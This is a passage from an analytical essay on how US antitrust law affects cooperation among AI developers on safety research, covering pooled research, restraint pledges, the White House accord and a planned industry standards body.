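The Act covers experiments, model testing and the exchange of research information. It also lets a venture operate on a "protected and proprietary basis" and license its results, so a pool that reserved some results for members could still qualify. But a court might find that excluding a competitor was unreasonable.

The Act doesn't protect exchanges of information about prices, sales or marketing that the research doesn't require, or restrictions on how members sell their products. A contract that made members delay a launch until they had applied the pool's methods might therefore lose protection. In Barrett's climate models, combining research and adoption in one agreement can drive members away. The risk of losing protection under American law is another reason for developers to keep the two in separate agreements.

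Informal cooperation also has less legal protection, because the Act guarantees the rule of reason only to people who make or carry out a contract. Two safety teams that exchange methods by email may be doing nothing wrong, but the Act doesn't clearly cover them.

Until December 2024, developers could also consult guidelines from the Department of Justice and the FTC, which described "safety zones" for collaborations the agencies would presume lawful. A research project qualified if at least three other independent efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. In the running example, even a pool of three developers would have left only two outside. The guidelines were most favourable to projects that left out much of the industry, but a safety pool works best when everybody joins. The agencies withdrew the guidelines without replacing them, and Felstead wants new ones that explicitly cover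 AI safety.

### Restraint is harder to agree on than research

Two American companies that signed the technology-for-restraint deal in Stafford and Trager's model would face serious legal trouble. One would agree to stop its research in return for the other's discoveries, which looks very much like an agreement to restrict output. OpenAI's charter makes a similar promise, except that OpenAI would give help rather than receive it. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Felstead argues that stopping alone would be a unilateral decision and so probably lawful, but assisting a rival requires the rival's consent and could turn the promise into an illegal agreement. The charter doesn't define which projects qualify, so the question may never come before a court.

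A developer can always pause by itself, but it has less reason to choose this than any other kind of restraint, since its rivals would carry on. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but removed that promise from its safety policy in February 2026.

Felstead doubts that most safety research would break the law. He thinks courts would probably uphold joint testing, shared incident reports and jointly built models, but that companies avoid such work because they fear an investigation. His evidence for this fear is mostly what companies say, such as Anthropic's 2024 request that the American government clarify what cooperation the law permits. But a company that doesn't want to share its research has a reason to blame the law. SEMATECH operated for years under the same rules, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without a new exemption.

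Still, the rules could be made clearer with little effort. Developers can already ask the Department of Justice to comment on a planned collaboration. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted an equivalent for AI, which would exempt the exchange of information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce a serious risk from a frontier model. The exemption would make the Forum's warnings safer to send, but it might also protect companies that described an ordinary business deal as risk reduction.

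### A waiver request and the White House accord

In his September 2026 call to slow AI development, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that leading developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He suggested that people could see this as "moat digging", or making it harder for new competitors to enter the market. SEMATECH's history gives some support to this worry, since its founders wrote rules that made membership expensive for small firms.

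On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Tam, in *United States*, describes it as part of the administration's preference for voluntary, industry-led safeguards. Thezvi interprets it as permission for the companies to meet and agree on safety standards.

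The permission gives the companies some protection, because the government would look foolish if it prosecuted them for cooperating at its invitation. But the accord isn't a law, and a later administration may take a different view. State attorneys general and private companies can also bring antitrust cases. A Canadian developer that felt shut out by American standards, for example, could sue despite the White House's permission.

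The accord doesn't set up a research fund, and neither do the ten principles for responsible AI that developers discussed with King Charles III in Britain. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that the principles were published in late 2026, with representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic present. Endorsing principles costs companies almost nothing, so their support is weak evidence that they would pay for a shared pool of safety research.

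### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The standards body may eventually involve more money. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed it in July 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American brokers. He wanted the new body to test the most powerful AI systems before release, and wrote that its funding should be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry".

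The plan originally included the government. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. A few days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that industry and government might soon agree. They did not, and *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the plan stalled because a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the administration.

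*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 15 September 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the three companies were working on the body. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 24 September 2026) cited unnamed sources who said the companies would go ahead without government oversight. The sources said the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, under the provisional name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. One news aggregator has since described it as launched, but neither the companies nor a major news outlet appears to have confirmed this, so it is safer to treat it as a plan.

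A Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构* (2026), gives the most detail about what the body would do:

- support safety tests by third parties before developers release a model
- write rules for reporting incidents
- turn the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards
- set qualifications for the people who audit models and companies

The companies were still discussing whether the body should test models itself, currently the job of a centre in the US Department of Commerce. They had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI until June 2026, about becoming its chief executive.

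Nobody has announced who else could join, what members would pay or how the body would punish a member that broke its rules. Such arrangements tend to succeed or fail on these terms. FINRA can enforce its rules because federal law requires most brokers that deal with the public to belong to it, so a broker that leaves loses its business. An AI developer that left a purely private authority could keep selling its models, so the authority would need another way to enforce its rules. For example, insurers or large customers might require its certification, much as insurers use INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a nuclear plant.

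Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules, but objects to a few companies writing them for everyone. Cohere has a stake in this because it competes with those companies, but the complaint has some force, since a testing requirement that costs every developer the same is a much heavier burden for a small one. Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, object instead that the industry can't be trusted to regulate itself. Letting small developers and independent experts vote on the standards would partly address both complaints, though the founders might then be less willing to pay for most of the work.

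None of the authority's reported functions involves paying for new safety methods. If it tested models itself, it would need research to keep its tests up to date, and the "substantial" funding Hassabis had in mind could make it a much larger pool for such research than the AI Safety Fund. Its main contribution would be to persuade developers to apply existing methods, which matters a great deal where protection depends on the weakest developer but won't produce new ones.

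Standards could still increase demand for research. If the authority required something no member can yet do, such as reliably prove that a model isn't deceiving its testers, members would have a shared reason to pay for a solution. Standards that only describe what members already do would not give them that reason, and three of the largest developers, who are choosing the first standards, will be tempted to write that kind.
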